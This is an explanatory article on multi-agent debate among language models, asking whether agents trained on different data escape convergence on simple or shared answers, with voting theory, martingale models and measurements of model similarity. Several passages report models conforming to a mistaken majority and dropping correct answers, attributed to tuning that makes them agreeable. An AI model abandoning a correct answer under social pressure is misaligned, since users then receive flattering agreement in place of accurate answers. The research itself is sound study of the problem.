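# Deliberation among language models trained on different data, and whether it avoids convergence on simple solutions

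## The idea, and three meanings of converging on a simple solution

Deliberation among language models is a way of getting one answer from several AI models. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage, and then tuned to follow instructions. Most AI systems send a request to one model and return what it writes. In deliberation, several models, or several copies of one model, answer the request separately. Each of these agents then reads and criticises the others' answers and revises its own before the system replies. One version of the proposal requires the agents to have been trained on different data. Its proponents hope that such a mixed team will find solutions that a single model would miss, and will be less likely to settle on the first simple answer it finds.

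The argument for using several models starts with the gaps in what any single model has learned. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, point out that a model learns from a fixed snapshot of text, in which minority dialects, private documents and recent events are scarce or missing. They doubt that further training will close the gaps, since retraining is expensive and tuning a model for one skill can damage others. *MoCo* (2026), which presents a software library for experiments in combining models, describes the broad goal of having models trained by different people on different data complement one another. Deliberation is one way to combine models. A system can also send each request to the most suitable model, add up several models' predictions for the next word, or merge their internal parameters. Deliberation works through written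 text alone, so it needs no access to a model's internals, but one model's mistake can spread to the others through that text.

The proposal combines different training data, which should make the agents' first answers more varied, with discussion, which makes their answers more alike. An experiment that reports only the team's final score can't show which of the two was responsible for that score.

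### The debate protocol

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) set out the form of deliberation that many later experiments use, called multi-agent debate. They were inspired by Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes intelligence as the product of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. An older proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, in which models argue before a human judge, is also called debate.

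In one of their examples, three agents work on 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18 for two rounds. The right answer is 3 + 63 + 19 − 378 = −293.

1. Each agent receives the question by itself and answers it. The answers are 378, −351 and −357, all of them wrong. (378 is the last product on its own.)
2. A program copies the other two agents' responses into each agent's prompt, and asks the agent to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
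3. Each agent answers again. The answers are now −293, −293 and 19.
4. The program takes a majority vote, which −293 wins by two to one.

Longer debates repeat the middle two steps. In this case, no two agents agreed after the first round and none was right, so a vote at that point could not have found the correct answer. Discussion can therefore produce an answer that no agent held at the start, which a vote over first answers cannot do. One chosen example doesn't show how often this happens.

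The agents exchange their reasoning as well as their results. When Du and colleagues passed on only the final answers, accuracy on such sums fell from 81.8% to 77.5%, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across academic subjects, from 71.1% to 63.0%. Although the method is called "debate", the agents in the arithmetic task are told to treat each other's answers as advice, and are not told to look for faults. The standard protocol also does not call for agents trained on different data. Apart from a small trial that paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 problems, all the agents in a debate were copies of one model, and in most of the experiments they had the same prompt too. They disagreed only because a language model picks each word partly at random, so two runs on the same question can differ.

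### Three things that "convergence" can mean

The worry that AI systems converge on simple solutions may refer to any of three problems, and a team of models can avoid one of them but still have another.

*Convergence in training.* Networks trained on different examples may still compute much the same function, because training tends to favour simple functions that fit the data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) adds that this simplicity bias grows with model size, which would leave large models with a smaller set of possible solutions, though *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that the evidence leaves global convergence an open question. If the bias is strong, training models on different data will produce less variety than expected. Researchers can test for this convergence without having the models communicate, by training them separately, giving them the same inputs,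 and comparing their outputs, errors or internal activity.

*Convergence on the obvious answer.* Models can give similar answers to a request that has many good ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most responses clustered around "time is a river", and a smaller group around time as a weaver. Models can agree in this way whether or not they work alike internally. Researchers can test for it by giving models an open-ended request many times and measuring how similar the answers are, but it is hard to decide how much similarity is too much. Jiang and colleagues turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as high. For comparison, they reported that responses to unrelated requests have a similarity close to zero, which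 they describe as a reference rather than a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder comparison, using pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also passed the 0.8 threshold. Two metaphors about time share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so an embedding places them near each other even when one is about a river and the other a candle. A good part of the measured similarity therefore comes from the shared request, but not all of it, because the same-request pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

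*Convergence in discussion.* Agents may begin with different answers and give up the less popular ones as they talk. Wynn and Satija (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that models often moved from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy could fall over a debate even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In the debates of Du and colleagues, between 89% and 96% of the agents' answers agreed by the end, depending on the task. The researchers describe the models as rather agreeable and suspect that this comes from the tuning that makes a model pleasant to use. Consensus on MMLU was 74.3% for a Llama model without that tuning and 100% for the version with it.

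Agents are sometimes right to come to agree with their peers. Two of the three agents in the arithmetic example did well to abandon their first answers, and *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) argues that members who are right can win over a mistaken majority if they voice their dissent. The test therefore has to compare the same agents' answers before and after discussion, and count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a controlled version in which each model answers alone, then answers again after a prompt says that several peers all agree on a different answer. Averaged over 23 models, a unanimous but wrong group made a model drop its own correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions, and on 71.0% of questions that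 asked it to recall a fact in its own words. The paper also measures how often a model that was wrong accepts a correct answer from its peers. Both rates matter, because an agent that never changed its mind would resist every error but learn nothing from the discussion. The peers in this experiment follow a script and never disagree among themselves, which puts more pressure on a model than an ordinary team would.

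Training models on different data is meant to counter convergence in training and convergence on the obvious answer. It does not directly address convergence in discussion, and may even make that convergence more harmful, because a team whose first answers differ more has more minority answers to lose.

These tests measure whether solutions are the same, not whether they are simple. Three agents can all return −293 because it is the correct answer, and several models could share an elaborate mistake. A collection of metaphors that comp ​ares time to a river, a candle and a train is varied, although each metaphor is a one-line commonplace. The "simple" in "simplicity bias" also describes the function that a network computes from all its inputs to all its outputs, and a network that follows a simple rule can still write a long and intricate reply. To show that a team avoids simple solutions,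 a researcher would have to count how many solutions differ and also score their complexity in a way that suits the task, such as by the number of steps in a proof or of constraints that a design satisfies. The researcher would also need to measure quality, because the simple solution is the best one for many problems.

### How agents can differ

Researchers have several means of making the agents in a team unlike one another. Only some of them touch the training data.

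| What differs between the agents | Does the training data differ? | What else changes or stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data, the bulk of the text a model learns from | Yes, from the start | Architecture and size can stay fixed |
| Fine-tuning data, a smaller set for further training | Yes, but only in the last part | The agents share everything the base model learned |
| Model family, such as Llama or Qwen | Yes, to an unknown degree | Architecture, size, tuning and developer differ too |
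| Retrieved evidence | No | Each agent reads different documents as it answers |
| Persona, a role that the prompt assigns | No | The model itself is unchanged |
| Sampling temperature, the degree of randomness in picking words | No | The model and its prompt are unchanged |

The cleanest test of the proposal would train several models of the same design on different text and keep everything else fixed. This is expensive, at least for pre-training. Feng and colleagues list methods that divide the pre-training data among specialised models, but note that the vast majority of work on collaboration reuses existing models at inference time. So a mixed team usually consists of public models from different families. *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes the differences in what these families can do to their architectures as well as their training corpora. When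 such a team does better than copies of one model, any of these differences could be the reason.

Their training data also overlaps, since different developers collect much of the same public web. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from separate companies may resemble each other because of shared data pipelines or training on text that other models wrote, but they could not check this because the companies keep their training details private. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) sorted models by vendor and generation and never put two from the same class in a mixed team. This is a sensible way to keep closely related models apart, but it doesn't measure how much training text the team members share.

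Personas are far cheaper, and Du and colleagues reported that telling the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised accuracy on MMLU from 71.1% to 74.2%. But they used only 100 questions, too few to establish a gain of three points. Ferreira and colleagues ran a more thorough test with 23 small open models and persona teams ranging from nearly identical roles to very distinct ones. Three near-identical personas lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.2 points compared with a debate without personas, and the most distinct teams recovered 2.9 of those points. Yet the agents' first answers disagreed no more in the most distinct teams than in the near-identical ones. Different prompts therefore need not produce different answers, and one should check whether different training data does before crediting it with any effect.

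### Accuracy, coverage and solution diversity

Variety among agents can improve a system's accuracy, coverage, or solution diversity. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the system's final answer is right. Coverage is the share on which at least one agent finds a good answer, whether or not the system chooses it. Solution diversity is the number of distinct final answers the system gives when it receives the same request many times.

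Mixing should help coverage most directly. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a comparison of human and model groups, gives a simple explanation for the value of diversity, which is that a group with more varied first answers is more likely to have at least one correct answer. But a correct answer from one agent still has to survive the discussion and the vote, and the study found that the group often overwrites it. High coverage with poor accuracy indicates that a group had correct answers but did not keep them.

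Variety inside the team does not guarantee variety in what the user receives. If five agents propose five different plans on every run, but the selection step always picks the most conventional, the proposals are varied while the system's solution diversity is as low as it can be. In the arithmetic example, the measures moved in opposite directions within one debate. The agents went from three distinct answers to two, while coverage and accuracy both went from failure to success. Losing variety doesn't matter for a sum, but it might be the whole reason for having a team when the user asks for research ideas.

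A measure of how many distinct answers there are should give a rare answer less weight than a common one, so Schaeffer and colleagues use the effective number of ideas. If idea *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the answers, the effective number is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Three equally common ideas give 3, and two ideas that split the answers nine to one give about 1.4. In their sample of 750 metaphors about time, a river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and the effective number over all the comparisons in the responses was 6.23. Some responses listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that committed to one, the effective number was 1.86. The experimenter has to decide whether a system that lists many options counts as more diverse than one that chooses, and here that decision changes the result more than threefold.

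### Self-consistency and the matched-budget control

A team that debates produces many answers before settling on one, and this is useful even without the debate. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed this with a single model in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled independent solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The method, called self-consistency, is based on the idea that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 solutions per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

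Beating a single answer is therefore weak evidence that debate helps. Three agents over two rounds write six answers, so the fair comparison is a vote over six independent answers, called the matched-budget control. When Du and colleagues ran this control on arithmetic, a single agent scored 67.0%, a vote over six answers 75.0%, and debate 81.8%, so more than half of the gain came from the extra answers rather than from discussion. The gain attributed to discussion depends heavily on how well the control does. In the first version of the paper, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), the vote scored 69.0% on the same task and debate the same 81.8%, which made the advantage of discussion look nearly twice as large.

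Matching the amount of text that debate and voting generate does not match their total computation. Ferreira and colleagues compared a debate among three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. The two methods generated almost the same amount of text, but the debating agents also had to read each other's responses in every round. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), counting both what the models read and what they wrote, and took 1.6 times as long. A control that matched total tokens would have given the vote more than nine answers.

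The control for a mixed team must also be mixed. Ferreira and colleagues use the same models in the same proportions, have each answer independently, and take a vote over all the answers. The difference in performance between self-consistency on the team's best model and this mixed vote measures what mixing contributes; comparing against a weaker model would make mixing look more useful than it is. The difference between the mixed vote and the mixed debate measures what discussion adds or takes away.

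All of this assumes that answers can match. Self-consistency needs a fixed set of possible answers, or at least a rule for deciding when two texts agree. Du and colleagues left the voting control out of their biography-writing task because they could not take a majority vote over whole biographies. For an essay or a design, an experimenter can still have independent agents write as many drafts as the debate would, but needs a method other than voting for selecting one, and that method becomes part of the experiment.

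## Theory: when separate training data helps and when discussion undoes it

### Voting and shared errors

A majority vote can be more accurate than any of the voters. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't make the others' mistakes more likely. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such agents, it is right 83.7% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes as a cornerstone of the theory of democracy. The theorem applies to independent voters who are each right more than half the time. If three independent agents are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the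 time.

Three agents that always err together stay at 70%, because the second and third votes only repeat the first. Most teams fall somewhere between these cases, and the average error correlation *r* shows where: it is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the agents always fail on the same questions. Correlation makes the share of correct votes swing more widely from one question to the next. The effective number of independent agents is the size of an independent team whose vote would swing just as much:

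N / (1 + (N − 1)*r*)

For five agents, a correlation of 0.1 gives 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6 effective agents, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5 / 3, or about 1.7. Adding more agents of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), the vote of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 is no steadier than that of about ten independent voters. Language models can be much more correlated than that, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests.

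However, the effective number alone is not enough to predict accuracy. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows why with a model in which all the agents copy one shared answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer independently. With three agents and *r* = 0.5, the majority is right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4% = 74.2% of the time. As the team grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% in the half of cases where agents answer independently, so overall accuracy approaches 85%, even though the effective number never exceeds two. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which uses only the effective number, would give the same large team an accuracy of about 73%.

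How much voting helps depends largely on whether shared errors can make most of the team wrong at once. Consider two large teams whose agents are all right 70% of the time on average. In the first team, each agent is right with probability 85% on half of the questions and 55% on the other half. The errors are correlated, but each agent is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so the majority vote of a large enough team is right on nearly all of them. In the second team, each agent is right with probability 85% on four-fifths of the questions and only 10% on the rest. Here the vote can't do better than 80%, however many agents take part, because most of them will probably get the remaining questions wrong. *Odds Law* proves the general result.

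Copies of one model are like the second team whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as more samples from one model vote, their accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Models trained on different data could exceed this limit if some of them know the answers to questions that the others regularly get wrong. *TRACE* (2026) equates the value of an extra agent with the reduction in correlation it brings, although this rests on a modelling assumption rather than a proof.

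But an extra agent must also be accurate enough to help. If three independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, which is worse than one agent at 70%. Each of the three would need to be right about 64% of the time to match it. If a developer divides one body of text among three models, each model trains on less text, and the resulting loss of accuracy could easily outweigh the gain from independence.

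### When only one agent is right

Suppose four of five agents have learned the same mistake, and the fifth has trained on the one source that corrects it. The mistake wins the vote four to one. Separate training data has improved the team's coverage but not the system's accuracy, and adding agents with the usual training data only makes the majority larger. The right answer needs more votes than any single wrong answer, but it doesn't need more than half of the votes, since two agents who agree can beat three who each make a different mistake.

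The main theoretical case for deliberation over voting is that an outvoted agent can give its reasons and the others can check them. Suppose five agents are asked whether 8,051 is a prime number. Four answer that it is, and the fifth answers that it equals 83 × 97. The other four may never have found these factors, but they can multiply them and confirm that the fifth is right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* describes this as the advantage of exchanging reasons, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues on similar grounds for examining agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers.

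The argument works only if the other agents can check what they are told. If the fifth agent learned the date of a treaty from an archive that the others weren't trained on, they can't confirm it. With four agents giving one date and one giving another, they could reasonably side with the majority. This is a problem for the proposal, because training on different data produces this kind of disagreement. The agents have to differ enough for one to find an answer that the others miss, but have enough in common for the others to recognise it. Separate training data therefore looks more promising when it teaches the agents different methods, whose results the others can test, than when it teaches them different facts. Agents that can look things up or run code could check more, but they have to do so early, because *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate removes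 the disagreement that an outside check would need.

A lone agent can also talk a correct majority into a mistake, and correct majorities are more common than mistaken ones. In the example of three independent agents at 70%, exactly two agents are right on 44.1% of questions, and exactly one is right on 18.9%. Discussion therefore raises accuracy only if a lone correct agent's chance of persuading the other two is more than 2.3 times a lone mistaken agent's (44.1 / 18.9). If correct dissenters succeed half the time and mistaken ones a tenth of the time, accuracy rises from 78.4% to 83.4%. If both succeed a fifth of the time, it falls to 73.4%.

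### Why repeated answers become hard to resist

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a theory of how agents respond to one another. They assume that a piece of text expresses an underlying idea, or latent concept. An agent reads the question and the previous round's responses, infers which concept lies behind them, and writes a response that fits. Let *x* be the question, *θ* a concept, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ the previous responses, and *φ* the agent's own make-up, including its training data and architecture. The agent then believes in each concept in proportion to

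P(*θ* | *φ*) × P(*x* | *θ*, *φ*) × P(*z*₁ | *θ*, *φ*) × … × P(*z*ₙ | *θ*, *φ*)

The first two terms represent the agent's own view of how plausible the concept is in general and how well it explains the question. The remaining terms represent the team's influence.

Because the terms multiply, repetition has a powerful effect. Suppose an agent is choosing between two concepts and initially favours the right one by four to one, a belief of 80%. Suppose also that each response expressing the wrong concept is twice as likely under that concept as under the right one. Each such response halves the odds, so one lowers the agent's belief in the right concept to 67%, three lower it to 33%, and five lower it to 11%. If the three responses came from copies of a model that had absorbed one mistake from one text, they would provide little more evidence than a single response, and the belief of an agent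 that allowed for this would fall only to about 67%. The formula does not allow for this because it treats the responses as independent evidence about the concept.

Estornell and Liu prove that, in a team of identical agents, the chance that another round of debate changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the team grows. They call this an echo chamber. They also prove that when enough responses express the same concept, an agent's next answer depends only on that concept, not on the other responses or even the question. Finally, they prove that the more agents share a misconception, the less accurate the team is on average at the end of an ordinary debate. By their definition, an agent has a misconception if it rates a wrong concept as a better explanation than the right one for more than half of the questions that the right one produces.

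Estornell and Liu treat training data as the likely source of shared misconceptions. In one example, several models asked about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" all confuse West Virginia with Virginia. Estornell and Liu argue that adding models will seldom correct such a mistake, because different models' training data is highly correlated. This is plausible but not proved, and no theorem measures how much two training sets overlap or specifies how different they must be. The result about repeated responses also applies to agents with different training. An agent that learned from unusual data will still go along with the others once enough of them agree, so different data helps only to the extent that it makes the first responses differ.

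Under the same formula, a lone correct agent can still persuade another. An undecided agent might read five responses that each favour the wrong concept by two to one, and so together favour it by 32 to 1. A proof that is a hundred times as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one would outweigh them, leaving the agent favouring the right concept by about three to one. But in this model enough repetition can outweigh any argument of fixed strength, and ten such responses, at 1,024 to 1, would outweigh this proof.

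Estornell and Liu propose three interventions, all of which change what the agents read between rounds:

- *Quality pruning* keeps the responses that are closest in meaning to the question.
- *Diversity pruning* keeps the responses that differ most from one another.
- *Misconception refutation* has a model list the errors in each response and then correct them with as few changes as possible.

Nobody can observe the concepts directly, so the two kinds of pruning compare embeddings of the text instead. The full method applies the interventions in the order above. Estornell and Liu tested it in ten-round debates among six agents. The table gives some of their results for single-model teams, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

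| Model and task | One agent | Ordinary debate | Quality pruning only | Diversity pruning only | Refutation only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 73 | 74 | 73 | 72 | 75 | 79 |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 53 | 88 | 86 | 85 | 92 | 93 |
| Llama-3, MMLU | 67 | 70 | 68 | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| Llama-3, arithmetic | 25 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 49 | 48 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 66 | 65 | 62 | 58 | 66 | 66 |

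On arithmetic, refutation alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement over ordinary debate. Diversity pruning alone made the results worse in every row, because it discards repeated answers whether or not they are correct. The theorem supporting pruning applies only when at least half of the agents share a misconception, and these models answered most MMLU questions correctly. Refutation examines the claims in a response, which is necessary when only one agent is correct. The proof that refutation helps is less informative than the experiment, because it assumes that a corrected response is closer to the truth than the original.

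These experiments don't show that the improved debate is better than voting. Six agents write at least 60 responses over ten rounds, and refutation needs further model calls, but no control had the same compute budget. The experiments also give little support for mixing models. With all three interventions, a team of three GPT-3.5 agents and three Mistral agents scored 87% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while a team of either model alone scored 85%. Each score has a stated margin of 1.2 points either way, so the ranges overlap slightly and the gain is uncertain. This was the only result in which a mixed team outscored a team made up of its stronger model alone. On arithmetic, the GPT-3.5 and Mistral team scored 68%, while the team of only GPT-3.5 agents scored 93%.

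### Why expected belief stays the same

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use a simpler model of debate and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, counting itself. (Formally, the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding the counts is a Bayesian update.)

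Take three identical agents that each give the right answer a weight of 7 and the wrong answer a weight of 3, so that their belief in the right answer is 70%. One round can go in four ways:

| Agents that answer correctly | Probability | New weights, right to wrong | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 7 to 6 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8 to 5 | 61.5% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 9 to 4 | 69.2% |
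| 3 | 34.3% | 10 to 3 | 76.9% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 70%, because on average 2.1 of the three answers are right and (7 + 2.1) / 13 = 0.7. Each answer that an agent reads has a 70% chance of being right, which is what the agent already believed, so reading the answers doesn't change its belief on average. A particular debate may still go well or badly. This makes the belief a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Choi and colleagues conclude that debate by itself does not improve expected correctness, and that the vote accounts for essentially all of the improvement.

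The theorem concerns each agent's belief, not the accuracy of the team's vote. In the example, a vote before any discussion is right 78.4% of the time. After one round, the agents share one of the four new beliefs, and a vote is right 78.0% of the time on average. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that the curve relating belief to majority accuracy flattens above one half. There, a fall in belief lowers the vote's accuracy more than an equal rise increases it, so accuracy drops on average. Below one half, the effect reverses. If the agents began with a belief of 30%, a round of discussion would raise the vote's accuracy from 21.6% to 22.0%. So even in this neutral model, discussion slightly lowers accuracy on questions the agents usually get right and slightly raises it on those they usually get wrong.

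Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using teams of five identical agents. Voting was right on an average of 76.9% of questions with a Qwen model and 72.4% with a Llama model, while the best debate format averaged 73.8% and 69.9%. Voting used only each agent's first answer, so it also needed much less computation than the debates.

They also found that the way answers are extracted can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% under Du and colleagues' earlier procedure for extracting answers from a model's text. When Choi and colleagues had the agents state their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the advantage that earlier work credited to discussion may have come from failures to extract answers.

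The prediction of constant belief fits some of their results better than others. They describe the agents' average accuracy across rounds as essentially flat, and with the Qwen model it was 80.2% on professional medicine questions in both the first round and the fifth. On formal logic, though, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The first exchange of answers may have lowered accuracy more than these series show, because the first round appears to come after it. On arithmetic, Qwen agents averaged 81.4% working alone but 54.0% in the first round. Improvement on some questions could also cancel out decline on others, so a flat average is weaker evidence of constant belief than it seems.

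### Agents with different beliefs, and agents that can check

The proof of the martingale result assumes that the list of possible answers is fixed, that agents respond to how often an answer appears and not to the argument for it, and that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. The last condition holds for identical agents that all read one another, but generally not for agents trained on different data.

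Suppose that one agent's belief in the right answer is 90%, two others' is 60%, and each agent has a total weight of 10. After one round, the first agent's expected belief falls to 85.4% and the others' rises to 62.3%, but the expected team average is still 70%. Choi and colleagues prove that this average is a martingale when all the agents have the same total weight and all read one another. So different starting beliefs are not enough to make discussion useful, because when the weaker agents learn from the stronger one, the stronger one loses as much as they gain together.

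Discussion can change the expected team average if some agents update less than others. If the 90% agent has a total weight of 30 and the others stay at 10, the expected average rises to 70.9% after one round. If the extra weight goes to the two weaker agents instead, it falls to 69.1%. In this model, discussion helps when the better-informed agents are also the ones that update less.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. Their agents state their confidence and give more weight to confident answers. They prove that this raises expected belief in the right answer if confident answers are more often right. Because language models tend to be overconfident, the researchers trained the agents to report their confidence accurately and to use the confidence reported by other agents. With a Qwen model, this method reached 58.7% accuracy on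 formal logic, compared with 54.8% for a simple vote, and 91.0% on GSM8K, compared with 90.8%.

They also tested varied first answers by having a program sample ten answers from one model and choose five that were as different as possible. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama, partly because the program had ten answers to choose from instead of five. Final accuracy rose much less, and on MMLU as a whole Qwen scored 74.3%, below the 76.4% of a simple vote. The counting model may explain why. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are all different, the most varied set of five still includes a right answer but contains at most two, so the share of right answers drops from 70% to 40% or less. Zhu and colleagues prove that variety improves the chance of success, but only by assuming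 that success becomes no less likely as the number of distinct answers grows, which is in doubt here. They agree that the rest of the debate is still a martingale when the first answers are varied.

None of these studies tested agents trained on different data. Zhu and colleagues used copies of one model, and the "heterogeneous" agents that Choi and colleagues tried differed only in their personas.

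Verification is a more serious challenge to the martingale result. An agent that multiplies 83 by 97 instead of counting its peers' answers has good reason to change its mind even if four others disagree. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this ability to the model of Choi and colleagues, as a private critique that each agent makes after reading its peers' responses. If the critique shifts weight towards the right answer on average, expected belief in that answer rises from round to round. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) obtains a similar result by having one leader revise its reasoning while the other agents only supply criticism. Both papers establish that discussion helps if agents can tell good arguments from bad ones, but whether a given team can do so must be tested experimentally.

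Choi and colleagues estimated how much an ideal check could add. They ran debates in which an agent that gave the right answer kept it from then on, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for voting. This is a generous upper limit, because wrong agents can try again every round without any risk that right agents will change their answers. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the truth. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority; in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both were more accurate on average than ordinary debate but less accurate than voting. They also can't help a lone correct agent, since they strengthen the majority against it.

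The ability to check answers seems to vary between models. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debates among copies of a small Qwen2.5 model behaved much as the martingale result predicts and gained little over a vote, while copies of a slightly larger and newer Qwen3 model improved from round to round. The paper's explanation is that debate helps when a correct minority answer comes up and the agents can recognise it. If so, to benefit from debate, a team needs varied first answers and the ability to check them.

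The proof does not cover open-ended tasks. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that there is no fixed list of possible stories and that agents don't revise a story by counting votes, so its expected quality could rise during a debate. It could equally fall, since no theorem covers this case. Choi and colleagues suggest extending their model by grouping responses with similar meanings and treating each group as one answer. When they had agents debate summaries of 30 news articles, the scores for overlap with reference summaries hardly changed from round to round. But a summary has to stay close to its article, so this is weak evidence about tasks where many quite different answers would be good.

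## Measurements of how alike separately trained models are

Whether a mixed team is worth assembling depends on how much models from different developers already differ. Researchers have compared such models' internal activity, their mistakes, and their responses to requests that have many good answers. The models work alone in all these comparisons, so discussion cannot explain any similarity between them.

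### Internal representations

As a language model reads a text, each layer of the network turns it into a long list of numbers, called the text's representation. Researchers compare two models by checking whether texts that get similar lists in one model also get similar lists in the other. For example, if one model gives similar lists to a sentence about dogs and a sentence about wolves, and a very different list to a sentence about tax law, they check whether the other model does the same. They can't compare the two models' lists number by number, because the lists differ in length and the same position may stand for different things.

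*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* makes this comparison with nearest neighbours. For each input, the researchers find the other inputs that each model treats as most similar to it. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that the two models share. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better also had representations closer to those of vision models, although the two kinds had learned from very different material. The hypothesis is that capable models are all approaching the same statistical description of the world, whatever data they learn from.

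The researchers give several reasons to expect this. The more tasks a model must do, the fewer ways it has of doing them all, and a larger model is more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Two large models could still produce the same outputs by different and needlessly complicated routes, but the researchers argue that simplicity bias, a tendency to favor simple solutions, works against this. A large network can fit its training data in more ways than a small one, but if the bias grows with size, the large one will still settle on one of a few simple fits.

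All of these reasons predict that likeness rises with size and ability, so the observed rise doesn't show that simplicity bias is at work. The simplicity argument also concerns different ways of fitting the same data. Two models trained on different data could each find the simplest fit and still arrive at different solutions. The researchers accept that models cannot fully converge if their inputs carry different information, and in one of their tests language models matched vision models better when given detailed captions of the pictures rather than brief ones. But different data does not guarantee different representations. The researchers cite Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who joined part of a vision network trained on one collection of images to part of a network trained on another and found that the combination still performed well. It is also unclear how far convergence has gone, because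 the score between language and vision models reached only 0.16 and the researchers leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They recorded the activity of 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main measure was centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, take a table with a row for every problem and a column for every unit in a layer, and subtract each column's average. If *X* and *Y* are the tables for two models, then

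CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. If each model had only one unit, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two units' activity across the problems. With many units, it is 1 when the two arrangements of problems differ only by rotation and overall scale, and 0 when they are unrelated.

Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while untrained models, whose weights were still random, averaged 0.864. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them less similar. At the least, a high CKA is poor evidence that two models have learned the same things.

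The claim that training makes models diverge is less certain. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in one pair of models, with a CKA of about 0.81 before training and 0.01 after it. But counting shared nearest neighbours reversed the order, with scores of 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained pair and 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained one. The suggested explanation is that trained networks contain a few very large activations, which dominate CKA. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Usama and Chang also counted shared neighbours and still found the untrained models more alike, at 0.592 against 0.435. The studies used different models and sampled the activity differently. Usama and Chang also report CKA values of 0.83 to 0.90 for trained models elsewhere, and they don't explain in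 the main text why these are so much higher than 0.612.

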